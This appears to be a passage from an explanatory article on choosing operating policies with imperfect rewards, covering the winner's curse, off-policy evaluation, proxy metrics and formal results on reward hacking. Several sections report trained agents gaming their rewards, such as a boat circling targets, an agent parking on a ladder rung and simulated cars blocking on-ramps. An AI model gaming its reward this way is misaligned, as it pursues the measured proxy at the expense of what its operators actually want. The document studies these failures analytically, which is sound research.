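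### Why splitting the data does not rescue a fitted model

When the weights become too large, analysts often fit a model that predicts the reward of every action in every case, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that fitted a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a model of this kind, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision.

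Using one model both to choose a policy and to score it brings back the winner's curse, because the optimiser favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates. The analyst can avoid this by fitting one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to score it, provided the models' errors are random. The second model's errors then have nothing to do with the choice. Splitting the data does not solve the problem if both models are wrong in the same places.

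Bastani and colleagues prove this with a simple example, which carries over to packing. Suppose the true reward rises steadily from 0 to 10 as tightness goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to 0 at a tightness of 1, where machines run out of memory. An analyst fits a straight line through zero to unlimited data spread evenly over the range. The line's typical error is only about 0.6, but it predicts a reward of 9.95 at a tightness of 1. The optimiser therefore picks a tightness of 1, where the true reward is 0. A second line fitted to new data also predicts 9.95 there.

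A more flexible model could follow the drop, but flexible models need regularisation, which restrains their estimates where data are scarce. In the second example, a trait improves people's results equally in two towns, A and B, but the records include almost nobody sent to A. The data can't show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, so the regularised model divides the effect evenly between the two explanations. It then wrongly predicts that people with little of the trait would do better in A. Models fitted to other samples divide the effect in the same way, so comparing their predictions seems to confirm a gain that does not exist.

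A safer way to use a model is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts from the model's prediction for each case and, wherever the old policy took the new policy's action, adds the weighted difference between the actual and predicted rewards. If the propensities are correct and the analyst chose the policy on separate data, a poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

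### The dispute over refugee placement

Agencies assign refugees to towns, and a 2018 study proposed using predicted employment to make better matches. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which a person's chance of work depended on the person and on the town, but never on the match between them, so no assignment could beat a random one. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned 1,000 new ones among 43 locations, and repeated this 250 times. The assignments appeared to raise employment by about 60% when scored with the 2018 study's method. Published gains for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Estimates from inverse probability weighting (IPW) were right on average but varied too much to be useful, because few refugees had gone to the location the new assignment gave them.

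The simulation shows that the scoring method can produce estimated gains where none exist. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the gains in the real data were false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who include several of the 2018 study's designers, tested whether they were in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They rescored the original assignments, and then a second set with newer models covering all of 2016. In both sets, about 34% of the refugees had found work. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

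| Method | Original assignments | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains. The results mostly support this, since the fitted model's estimates are not consistently higher than the other two. But the intervals are wide enough to include both almost no gain and twice the predicted gain, and with the newer models the IPW estimate is only half the fitted model's. When the team merged the locations that had each received under 1% of past placements, the IPW estimate for the original assignments rose to 17.7 points, with an interval of 4.2 to 31.1.

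They suggest that regularisation may have pulled their models' predictions too far toward the average, understating the benefit of a good match. In the simulation, similar models overstated it. An operator with only a fitted model can't tell in advance whether it overstates or understates the benefit.

### Choosing a policy that the data can test

Correcting the estimate leaves the operator with the same policy, and the data may not be able to confirm that policy as an improvement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method that changes which policy is chosen. It considers both the expected improvement over the old policy and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. The z-score determines whether a later test will find the improvement statistically significant.

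Suppose the old policy packs tightly 10% of the time. A new policy that always packs tightly gives those records a weight of 10 and the rest 0, so nine-tenths of the data are ignored. A policy that packs tightly 20% of the time gives weights of 2 and 0.89, so every record still counts. The policy with the highest expected z-score likewise stays close to the old one and makes a small improvement that the data can confirm. Moving further away than that raises the expected reward but always lowers the expected z-score. Choosing by expected z-score suits an operator who will not switch without evidence, but an operator who has to choose a policy anyway gives up expected reward for confirmation that doesn't affect the decision.

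### Simulators and recorded traces

Operators often score candidate policies in a simulator or by replaying a trace, a recording of past jobs, under each policy. Both methods use few resources and don't disturb users. But a trace records how jobs and users behaved under the old policy, and they may behave differently under a new one.

Suppose ten jobs arrive every hour and each runs for an hour in the trace, so about ten jobs run at once. If a tighter packing policy slows every job by 20%, about twelve run at once, and the extra two slow the others further. The replay uses the recorded running times, so it still shows ten jobs running at once and makes the tighter policy look better than it is. The trace also omits how users might react to the new policy, such as by resubmitting a crashed job or asking for more memory next time. The more a candidate policy differs from the one that produced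 the trace, the less reliable its score is, and replaying more traces from the same period does not help.

A simulator can include such reactions if engineers know what they are and model them correctly. Lécuyer and colleagues point out that building and maintaining an accurate simulator of a complex, changing system can take as much work as the system itself. A thorough search may also find policies that score well only because of the simulator's errors.

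IPW uses real outcomes but has a similar limit. It assumes that one decision does not change the results of later ones. Lécuyer and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when an action changes the load on a system or the contents of its cache, where it stores recently used data. They consider the assumption reasonable for rebooting machines, where each decision is a single step. The refugee estimates, whether from a fitted model or IPW, assume that one person's chance of finding work does not depend on where the others go. That could be false if an algorithm sends many people with the same skills to one town.

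### What reduces these errors

The simplest protection is to measure the winner again. In the example of ten equal policies, the winner's first measurement averages 16.6 and its second averages 12. An operator who collects new data for the second measurement can still use all the existing data to choose. The new data have to come from real outcomes, because another replay of the same trace would repeat its errors. When new data are unavailable, the operator can use cross-fitting, which chooses on one half of the old data and scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting usually gave the least biased estimates when the candidates were nearly equal.

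Shrinking the estimates toward the mean needs no extra data. Each policy's reading is replaced by

α × reading + (1 − α) × average of all readings

where α = (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of this reading's error). The analyst estimates the variance of the true values from how much the readings vary beyond what error would explain.

Suppose the readings average 12 and the true values have a standard deviation of 3. A little-tested policy with a reading of 17 and an error of standard deviation 3 has α = 0.5, so its estimate is 14.5. A well-tested policy with a reading of 16 and an error of standard deviation 1 has α = 0.9 and an estimate of 15.6, so it now ranks first. When all the readings are equally precise, shrinking changes the scores but not the order. Berman and colleagues note that the variance of the true values is hard to estimate with few candidates,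 and that shrinking underestimates a policy that really is far better than the rest.

Randomised trials include the reactions that recordings leave out, because real users and jobs respond to the new policy. They are less reliable when the groups affect each other, for example if work delayed on one set of machines moves to the other. Each policy also has to run live, and the results apply only to the policies in the trial. A trial of many policies also has a winner's curse, so the last step should compare one chosen candidate with the reference policy on new data. Google did this when it compared its combined packing rule with Borg's default for a month.

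An operator can also design the next trial around the choice it will inform. Higbee (2026), in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, uses a first round of data to work out which unknowns matter most for choosing a policy, then designs a second round to measure them. Applied to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep children in school, the method cut the estimated regret of the chosen subsidy by as much as 70% compared with the original design, which would raise graduation rates by about 1.5 percentage points. These figures depend on a fitted model of how families respond to payments, and only a real second round could confirm them.

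## How does a reward come to differ from what the operator wants?

Measuring the winning policy a second time removes luck from its score, but if the reward formula omits something the operator cares about, every repeat measurement will omit it too. The gap between reward and objective is rarely deliberate and usually grows over several reasonable steps, as people state targets, choose measurements, weight them, and set the period to measure over.

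### From a target to a number

Scheduling in mobile networks illustrates these steps. A base station shares its radio capacity among the devices around it. An operator can divide the network into slices, virtual networks that each serve one kind of application, such as video streaming or remote surgery. A scheduler decides every millisecond how much capacity each slice gets. It receives the requirements as intents, formal statements of what the network has to deliver. In *Intent-based Radio Scheduler for RAN Slicing*, Nahum, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) built a reward from such intents and trained a scheduler on it in simulation.

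An intent can set three targets: the minimum data rate for a slice's users, the longest their data should wait in a buffer, and the largest share of it the network may lose. Some of what users want is already lost when these targets are set. A player, for example, wants a game that responds at once. Nahum and colleagues cite 45 megabits per second and a delay of 40 milliseconds as the requirements for the best experience on one gaming service. Their simulated gaming slice has targets of 50 megabits per second and 80 milliseconds, and the 80 milliseconds cover only the wait in the buffer, which is one part of the delay a player notices.

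A rough target is still more useful than none. Some earlier schedulers maximised throughput (data delivered per second) or minimised delay, so nobody could check whether a slice had got what it needed. When the team adapted one of these schedulers to their tests, it missed more targets than any other method. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, since its reward contained no targets.

The next step turns each target into a score. A user whose throughput is below the target gets a negative score equal to the shortfall divided by the target, so 27 megabits per second against a target of 30 scores −0.1. Above the target, the score rises from 0, reaches 1 at 110% of the target, and stays there. This lets the scheduler detect when a slice's margin is shrinking. The slice's score is the average of its users' scores, which can hide how poorly the worst-off user is served. Suppose five people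 stream video in a slice whose only target is an average of 30 megabits per second, and all of them have data waiting.

| Allocation | Average throughput | Target met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five get 31.5 | 31.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Four get 33, one gets 0 | 26.4 | No | 0.6 |

The allocation that misses the target earns the higher score. Under this formula, a viewer who gets 10% more than the target raises the score as much as a viewer who gets nothing lowers it.

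The scheduler then needs one number for the whole network. Each slice counts by its worst metric, and the reward falls into one of three bands:

- If every slice meets its targets, the reward is the average of the slices' scores, between 0 and 1.
- If only regular slices fall short, it is the average over those slices, between −1 and 0.
- If any high-priority slice falls short, it is the average over the high-priority slices that do, minus 1, so it lies between −2 and −1.

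An earlier design used hand-set weights of 2 for high-priority slices and 1 for regular ones. Nahum and colleagues note that it is unclear how to set these weights when the mix of slices changes. The bands avoid that problem, but the reward can fall when a slice improves. If two high-priority slices score −0.2 and −0.8, their average is −0.5 and the reward is −1.5. If the scheduler then fully repairs the slice at −0.2, the average includes only the −0.8, and the reward drops to −1.8.

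A reward can also differ from the operator's target because it is measured over a short time. The scheduler measures data loss over the last ten milliseconds. One industrial-control slice has a reliability target of 99.999999%, or one lost packet in 100 million. At 5 megabits per second and 8,192 bits per packet, each user sends about six packets in ten milliseconds, so the measured loss is either zero or at least about one in six. It therefore meets the target only if no packet was lost in those ten milliseconds. Checking the actual target for a single user would take around 45 hours of traffic.

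Despite these flaws, training with this reward produced a better scheduler than the alternatives when the team trained and tested on the same mix of slices. Across ten mixes, it reduced missed targets by 40% for high-priority slices and 20% overall. A single scheduler trained on many mixes did poorly on new ones and had the worst shortfalls on high-priority slices of any method compared. These results all count missed targets and don't measure whether the players and surgeons would have been satisfied.

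### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward and the objective that can change which policy looks best. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports experiments with agents trained on nine deliberately faulty rewards and sorts such differences into three kinds. The reward can give the right concerns the wrong relative importance (misweighting), use the wrong measurement for a concern (ontological misspecification), or measure over too narrow a range of places or times (scope misspecification). The paper illustrates these with road traffic, and all three can occur in the packing example.

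Policy B frees six more machines than policy A but causes one more failure, and the reward subtracts only 2 for each failure. If a failure is as bad for the operator as losing 8 machines, A is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and B is worth 16 − 16 = 0. A is the better policy whenever a failure is as bad as losing more than 6 machines, but the reward still ranks B first. The counts of machines and failures are accurate, and only the weight on failures is wrong. This weight is hard to set because failures differ. A crash in an overnight report may do almost no harm, while one on a payment page may do a great deal, so a single weight is wrong for at least one of them.

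A reward can measure the wrong thing even when its weights are right. Suppose the system counts restarts, while the operator cares about the errors that users see. For A and B the two counts happen to agree. Then someone adds policy D, which frees 18 machines and never lets a task crash, but slows tasks so much that some requests time out, causing five errors. D has no restarts and a reward of 18, but its true value is 18 − 10 = 8, below B's 12. Counting restarts more carefully would not help, since the count is already correct. Pan and colleagues give the example of trying to reduce congestion by raising the average speed of vehicles when the aim is to shorten the average commute. The two goals diverge when a policy raises the average speed by holding some cars still.

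Policy C's six unlogged failures are a problem of scope, because the log records the right events but not at all times. Increasing the penalty for each logged failure doesn't make up for the missing ones.

| Charge per logged failure | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 | C |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | C |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 | A |

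B has the highest true value, but no charge gives it the highest reward. The log records every failure under A and B but only a third of those under C, so tripling the charge doesn't correct the reward. It would correct it exactly if the log recorded a third of the failures under every policy. A city has the same problem if it measures speed only on highways because measuring every road is too expensive. The highest-reward policy may then push congestion onto local streets.

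Each kind of error has a different remedy. Misweighting requires discussing trade-offs with the operator, a narrow scope requires more coverage, and a wrong concept requires a different measurement. One reward can have all three errors. In the radio network, the hand-set weights of 2 and 1 could be wrong, the reward uses the wait in the buffer in place of the delay a player notices, and the ten-millisecond window is too short for the reliability target.

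### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Engineers often reward progress toward a goal because success may be too rare to learn from. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go, using an example with only three states.

In the common state, nothing happens and each step is worth 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental goal, a necessary but unpleasant stage worth −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a large amount M. After one step there, it returns to the common state. A person who wants the largest average value per step wants the agent to keep moving.

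With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent waits 100 steps on average for its chance, then spends one step at each goal. A cycle lasts 102 steps and is worth 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward matches the true value everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a bonus of 5 (M/20) for being close to success.

| What the agent does | Average reward per step | Average true value per step |
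|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving | 105/102 = 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The highest-reward policy reaches the instrumental goal once and never leaves, which gives the lowest possible true value. The bonus is only a twentieth of the final prize, but the agent can collect it at every step. If the wait averaged 10 steps instead of 100, a cycle would last 12 steps and earn 105/12 = 8.75 per step, more than the 5 for staying, so the same reward would produce the right behaviour. The two policies earn the same reward per step when the wait averages 19 steps.

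Marklund and colleagues define the error as a mixture:

reward = (1 − β) × true value of a state + β × true value expected to follow from it

Allowing for a change of scale, β measures how much the reward mixes means with ends. For any fixed β above 0, however small, the highest-reward policy provably gets stuck in this way if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. Two suggested warning signs for other environments are that the states with high true value are hard to revisit, and that some states with low true value lead toward them and are easy to revisit.

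Rewards have differed from what operators wanted in real cases, though so far mostly in games. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements, with no hand-written bonus for the ladder, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. People's judgements depend partly on what they expect to happen next. For example, a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may be thinking of health rather than taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose like this, one common way of learning a reward from choices can learn how good people expect the future to be instead of how good the present is.

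A reward can differ from what the operator wants when it includes a bonus for an intermediate step. Suppose the operator of a cluster wants to switch off spare machines, which is possible only when demand is low, and the reward includes a bonus for emptying a machine first. Machines can be emptied at any hour, so a policy could earn the bonus all day by emptying and refilling them, interrupting tasks with every move. In some settings, designers can avoid this with a method published in 1999 that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies rank highest.

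### Early signals of late results

The outcome an operator wants may take months to appear. Companies that test changes to a website or app call the outcome they care about most the north star metric, which may be whether subscribers stay or how much they eventually spend. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), such outcomes can take 30, 60 or 90 days to appear, but companies must decide sooner. They therefore judge changes by a short-term proxy, which statisticians call a surrogate.

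A surrogate index combines several short-term readings to predict a long-term outcome. Analysts fit the model on past data, then compare its predictions for users under the new policy and the old one. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that once the early readings are known, knowing the policy does not help predict the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the relation between early and late outcomes in the past data still holds in the new test. Misleading headlines would break surrogacy if they led people to watch as much in the first two weeks as satisfied viewers do, but left them annoyed. The model would then predict the same loyalty for both groups.

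In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method against 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 test arms (each a group of members given one new version). Their model used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict each member's daily average for that outcome over 63 days. They then compared the resulting conclusions with those from the full 63 days of data.

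The index and the 63-day results agreed in about 95% of cases. A rule that always answered "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time, because about 79% of the arms had no statistically significant effect at 63 days. Of the arms that an operator would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days. The operator would have launched 65% of all the arms with a significantly positive effect and none with a significantly negative one.

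Missing a third of the winners may be acceptable if shorter tests let operators run more tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that operators would need to run about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to gain as much, and the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. The estimate assumes that extra tests need few extra resources, that their ideas are equally good, and that gains from different tests add up. The 63-day results also contain chance error, which may explain some of their disagreements with the index. However, the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely, and two months is a short time for judging long-term effects on a subscription service.

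Netflix's outcome had an obvious short-term version. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, participants listed cases where a metric's early value may predict its later value poorly. These include travel bookings, which are too infrequent; early revenue, when a platform can raise it by making the product less engaging; and metrics for new or radically changed products. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores the reliability of a proxy that a company already uses and looks for groups of users for whom the proxy fails.

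### A sensitive metric or a faithful one

A good proxy should respond clearly to a change in policy and move in the same direction as the long-term outcome (the "north star"), but these two properties tend to conflict. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. It measured sensitivity as the share of experiments in which a metric showed a significant effect, and faithfulness as the correlation between a metric's short-term effects and the long-term effects on the north star. The more sensitive metrics were generally less faithful, and the short-term value of the north star itself was the least sensitive and most faithful. By weighting several metrics together, the researchers found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction.

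The better choice between a sensitive metric and a faithful one depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a proxy by

quality = c / √(1 + noise/signal)

where c is the correlation between the proxy's true effects and the true long-term effects. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect in one experiment, and signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. Noise falls in proportion to the number of users. Suppose clicks have a correlation of 0.6 with the long-term outcome and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1 in a small test, and hours watched have 0.9 and 4.

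| Size of test | Quality of clicks | Quality of hours watched |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ten times larger | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test and hours watched in the large one, so a company that uses the same proxy for every test will sometimes use the wrong one. Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the correlation and the signal from past experiments, after removing the variation that chance would produce. They tried the method on 307 real tests. It assumes that the next test resembles the previous ones.

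When a company can measure its north star during a test, but only imprecisely, it can combine the north star with a proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, takes a weighted average of a change's effects on the two metrics and sets the weights to maximise the expected gain in the north star from the changes that the company launches. Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, where the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, and about 25% had one on plays.

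The best weights depended strongly on the number of members per arm. With fewer than about 2 million, all the weight went to clicks. At 5 million, the median, clicks got 52% and plays 48%, and at 25 million plays got about 90%. The blend had the highest expected gain at every size. Clicks alone also did better than plays alone at every size, so in this programme an imperfect proxy was a better guide than an accurate but noisy metric.

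In simulations where a change had no effect on the north star, Chou found that a rule of launching on the proxy alone approved the change far more often than the intended 5% of the time, and that the rate rose with the size of the test. This happened because the change did move the proxy, and a larger test detects that movement more reliably. More data reduce chance error but don't correct the mismatch between the proxy and the north star. The blend avoids this problem by relying more on the north star as the test grows, though it still depends on the north star being what the operator wants.

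Netflix regularly uses a learned proxy, a weighted combination of metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how a team built it, compared it with the existing proxy on 123 past tests by estimating the gains from using each to decide launches, and persuaded the company to adopt it. Netflix had computed the new proxy for 257 tests by the time of the paper. The team chose past tests similar to those they expected to run, mainly improvements to recommendations, so the evidence is strongest for such changes.

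### When measured work crowds out the rest

Economists studied a similar problem with employees long before software chose policies. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who pays a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may drill what the test covers instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may neglect quality or wear out the machines.

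In their main model, a worker finds an hour on one task as tiring as an hour on another. If a teacher with 30 hours a week cares only about pay and effort, even a small bonus for test scores moves all 30 hours to the test, because hours spent on curiosity earn nothing extra. The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when the test accurately measures basic skills, provided that people do some work without a bonus. More generally, the case for paying by results on one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

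The comparison between workers and software holds where measured and unmeasured results compete for the same resource. On a packed machine, each gigabyte of memory can hold another task, which counts as savings, or stay free to protect against a crash that the log may miss. A selector that goes by reward will fill the gigabyte whenever the savings outweigh the failures it can count. This doesn't require effort, fatigue or dislike of risk, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say their own analysis does not depend on the worker disliking risk.

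These remedies work less well when a selector chooses policies by reward. Many teachers care about curiosity and will make time for it despite the bonus, but a selector compares only rewards, so it preserves unmeasured results only by chance. An employer can also make a bonus smaller, and a person who weighs it against effort may respond less. But dividing every number in a selector's reward by ten leaves the policies in the same order, so the selector picks the same one. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to stop choosing by reward and keep the reference policy, which avoids the losses from C but also gives up the savings from B.

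Employers' rules for workers carry over to operating policies better than their pay schemes do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure, as when a firm forbids its salaried staff to do outside business during working hours. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw attention from the others. An operator can similarly forbid packing beyond a certain tightness, or keep a reserve of memory that the selector cannot allocate. A limit that excludes C would leave B as the highest-reward policy, even if the log were still incomplete.

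## Can an imperfect reward still pick the right policy?

A reward with errors can still lead to the best choice, as long as it ranks the right policy first. The packing reward did so when the candidates were A and B, but failed when C was added, although its formula had not changed. An operator therefore needs to know which errors are harmless for which candidates.

### When the errors have a limit

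Suppose the reward R and the true value V of every candidate differ by at most e. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value and c the one with the highest reward, which the selector picks. Then:

1. V(c) is at least R(c) − e, because the two differ by at most e.
2. R(c) is at least R(b), because the selector picked c.
3. R(b) is at least V(b) − e, again because the two differ by at most e.

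Joining the steps gives

V(c) ≥ R(c) − e ≥ R(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

so the chosen policy is within 2e of the best one. The factor of 2 is there because the two errors can point in opposite directions. If e is 3, a policy worth 12 and a policy worth 6 can both have a reward of 9, and a selector that picks the second loses 6.

With only A and B on the list, e is 0 and the choice is right. Adding C raises e to 12, so the bound allows a loss of up to 24. That bound is useless because the true values run from 4 to 12, so no choice could lose more than 8.

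The loss also has an exact formula. If D is a policy's divergence, its reward minus its true value, then

V(b) − V(c) = [D(c) − D(b)] − [R(c) − R(b)]

For B and C this is (12 − 0) − (16 − 12) = 8. An error common to every policy cancels out in the formula, so it doesn't change the ranking. If the log missed exactly one failure under each policy, every divergence would be 2 and the order would still be correct. The operator can also be sure that the winner is the best policy if its reward is more than 2e above every other candidate's. C leads B by 4, which would be enough if e were below 2.

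The hard part is knowing e. An operator who audits A and B finds no gap but learns nothing about C. Some research on learning agents assumes a fixed maximum gap between reward and true value in every situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the gap can be arbitrarily large in some situations, so the assumption does not apply in those cases.

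The correlation between reward and true value across the candidates can mislead in the same way. A and B have rewards of 8 and 12 and true values of 8 and 12, so the correlation is 1. This is weak evidence, because any two policies that differ in both reward and true value have a correlation of either 1 or −1. Adding C makes the rewards 8, 12 and 16 and the values 8, 12 and 4. The rewards differ from their average by −4, 0 and 4, and the values differ from theirs by 0, 4 and −4. The products of these differences add up to −16 and the squares add up to 32 for each set, so the correlation falls to −16/32 = −0.5.

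### Rewards that never reverse a ranking

An operator could ask for a reward that never puts two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward and a true value hackable on a given set of policies if the two rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie in one ranking does not count as a reversal, so an unhackable reward may score two policies equally even when their true values differ.

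Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the other two together are worth twice as much. A reward that treats all rooms as equal can also be unhackable or hackable, depending on what the rooms are worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rough rule, a reward can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it includes.

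In the packing example, the result depends on how many of C's nine failures are logged. A's reward is 8 and B's is 12 regardless.

| C's failures in the log | Reward of C | Order of C in the reward | Hackable? | Selector picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | Last, as in true value | No | B |
| 7 | 8 | Tied with A | No | B |
| 6 | 10 | Above A | Yes | B |
| 5 | 12 | Tied with B | Yes | B or C |
| 3 | 16 | First | Yes | C |

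With six failures in the log, the reward ranks A and C in the wrong order, but the selector still picks the best policy. A selector that always runs the top candidate therefore doesn't need an unhackable reward. An unhackable reward does protect a selector that stops partway, such as one that moves from A to the first policy it finds with a higher reward.

The row with seven logged failures illustrates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They prove that for any true value and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable reward that neither scores all the policies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true value does. They do this by gradually changing the true value into a reward that reverses some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before they can change places, so at the first tie no pair has reversed and the reward is unhackable. They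 also choose the path of this change so that the reward never scores every policy equally.

But when the set contains every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives all policies the same score or both rank all policies identically. So a useful reward that is simpler than the true value can always reverse the order of some pair of policies.

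A numerical example shows how the proof works for policies that flip a weighted coin at the start and then stick to the result. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on both reward and true value, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third policy, P, has a reward of 4 and a true value of 7. Both measures rank these three policies in the same order. Now add a policy that runs the best one with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise. It averages 5.5 on both measures, so it ranks above P by reward and below P by true value. The same construction works whenever P's two scores differ, because some probability always gives an average between them. The two measures avoid such a reversal only if every policy's scores on them are equal after a change of scale, in which case the rankings are identical.

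The coin argument does not cover policies that depend only on the current situation, because they would have to flip the coin at every step instead of once. In a hallway, flipping at every step produces wandering, while flipping once produces a walk in one direction. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for these policies with a geometric argument. They also show that it holds among policies with nearly the highest reward and among policies with almost no randomness, so removing the obviously bad policies is not enough to avoid it.

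These results are fairly encouraging for an operator with a short list. A list of ten policies has 45 pairs, and auditing the ten policies shows whether the reward reverses any pair. The audit covers only those policies, so the operator has to check again after adding one. Letting the selector mix listed policies at random creates new reversals, but it does not change which policy comes first, because a mixture's average reward is never higher than that of the highest-reward policy in it. The existence theorem is little practical help, since building the unhackable reward requires knowing the true ranking.

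Skalse and colleagues consider their own definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts policies with high true value and low reward, which a search for reward is unlikely to find, and missing them does no harm. A hackable reward also does not necessarily lead to hacking. They advise using rewards learned from people's judgements to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

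### Agreement under a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works in the situations they know. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a reward as an acceptable proxy if it correlates positively with true value across the situations and actions that occur while a reference policy runs. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy.

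One of their examples comes from Pan and colleagues, who used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps to keep the highway moving. The correlation was real, but it came from traffic in which drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently.

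This suggests charging a policy for moving away from the situations that the reference policy visits. The measure Laidlaw and colleagues use is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share

where a share is the fraction of time a policy spends in a situation (and taking a given action there), and the sum covers all situations. Dividing by the reference share makes it expensive to spend much more time in situations that used to be rare.

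Their theorem gives a minimum for the change in true value:

(V_new − V_ref)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(R_new − R_ref)/σ_R − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between reward and true value under the reference policy, and σ_R and σ_V are their standard deviations under it. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the reward and the true value on a common scale by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results z_R and z_V.
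2. Let u = z_R − r × z_V, the part of the reward that true value does not account for. Under the reference policy, u averages 0 and has a variance of 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r².
3. Under the new policy, the average of u is the sum of u × (new share − reference share). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists multiplied, this is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
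4. The average of u under the new policy is also the scaled gain in reward minus r times the scaled gain in true value. Rearranging gives the theorem.

The unexplained part of the reward can therefore grow only as far as the new policy moves away from the old one. For example, in a made-up cluster, a roomy machine earns a reward of 0, while full and overfull machines both earn 10 because the overfull machines' crashes do not reach the log. The true values of roomy, full and overfull machines are 0, 10 and −10, respectively. Under the reference policy, 50% of machines are roomy, 49% are full and 1% are overfull, so r is 0.92, σ_R is 5 and σ_V is 5.2. Two candidate policies each reduce the roomy share to 30%.

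| Policy | Full | Overfull | Reward | χ² | Guaranteed change in value | Actual change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 1% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 69% | 1% | 7 | 0.16 | at least +1.4 | +2.0 |
| Candidate 2 | 49% | 21% | 7 | 4.08 | no worse than −2.1 | −2.0 |

Both candidates earn the same reward, but the overfull share under candidate 2 is 21 times what it was. A selector can use this by maximising

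R − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_R × √(1 − r²)

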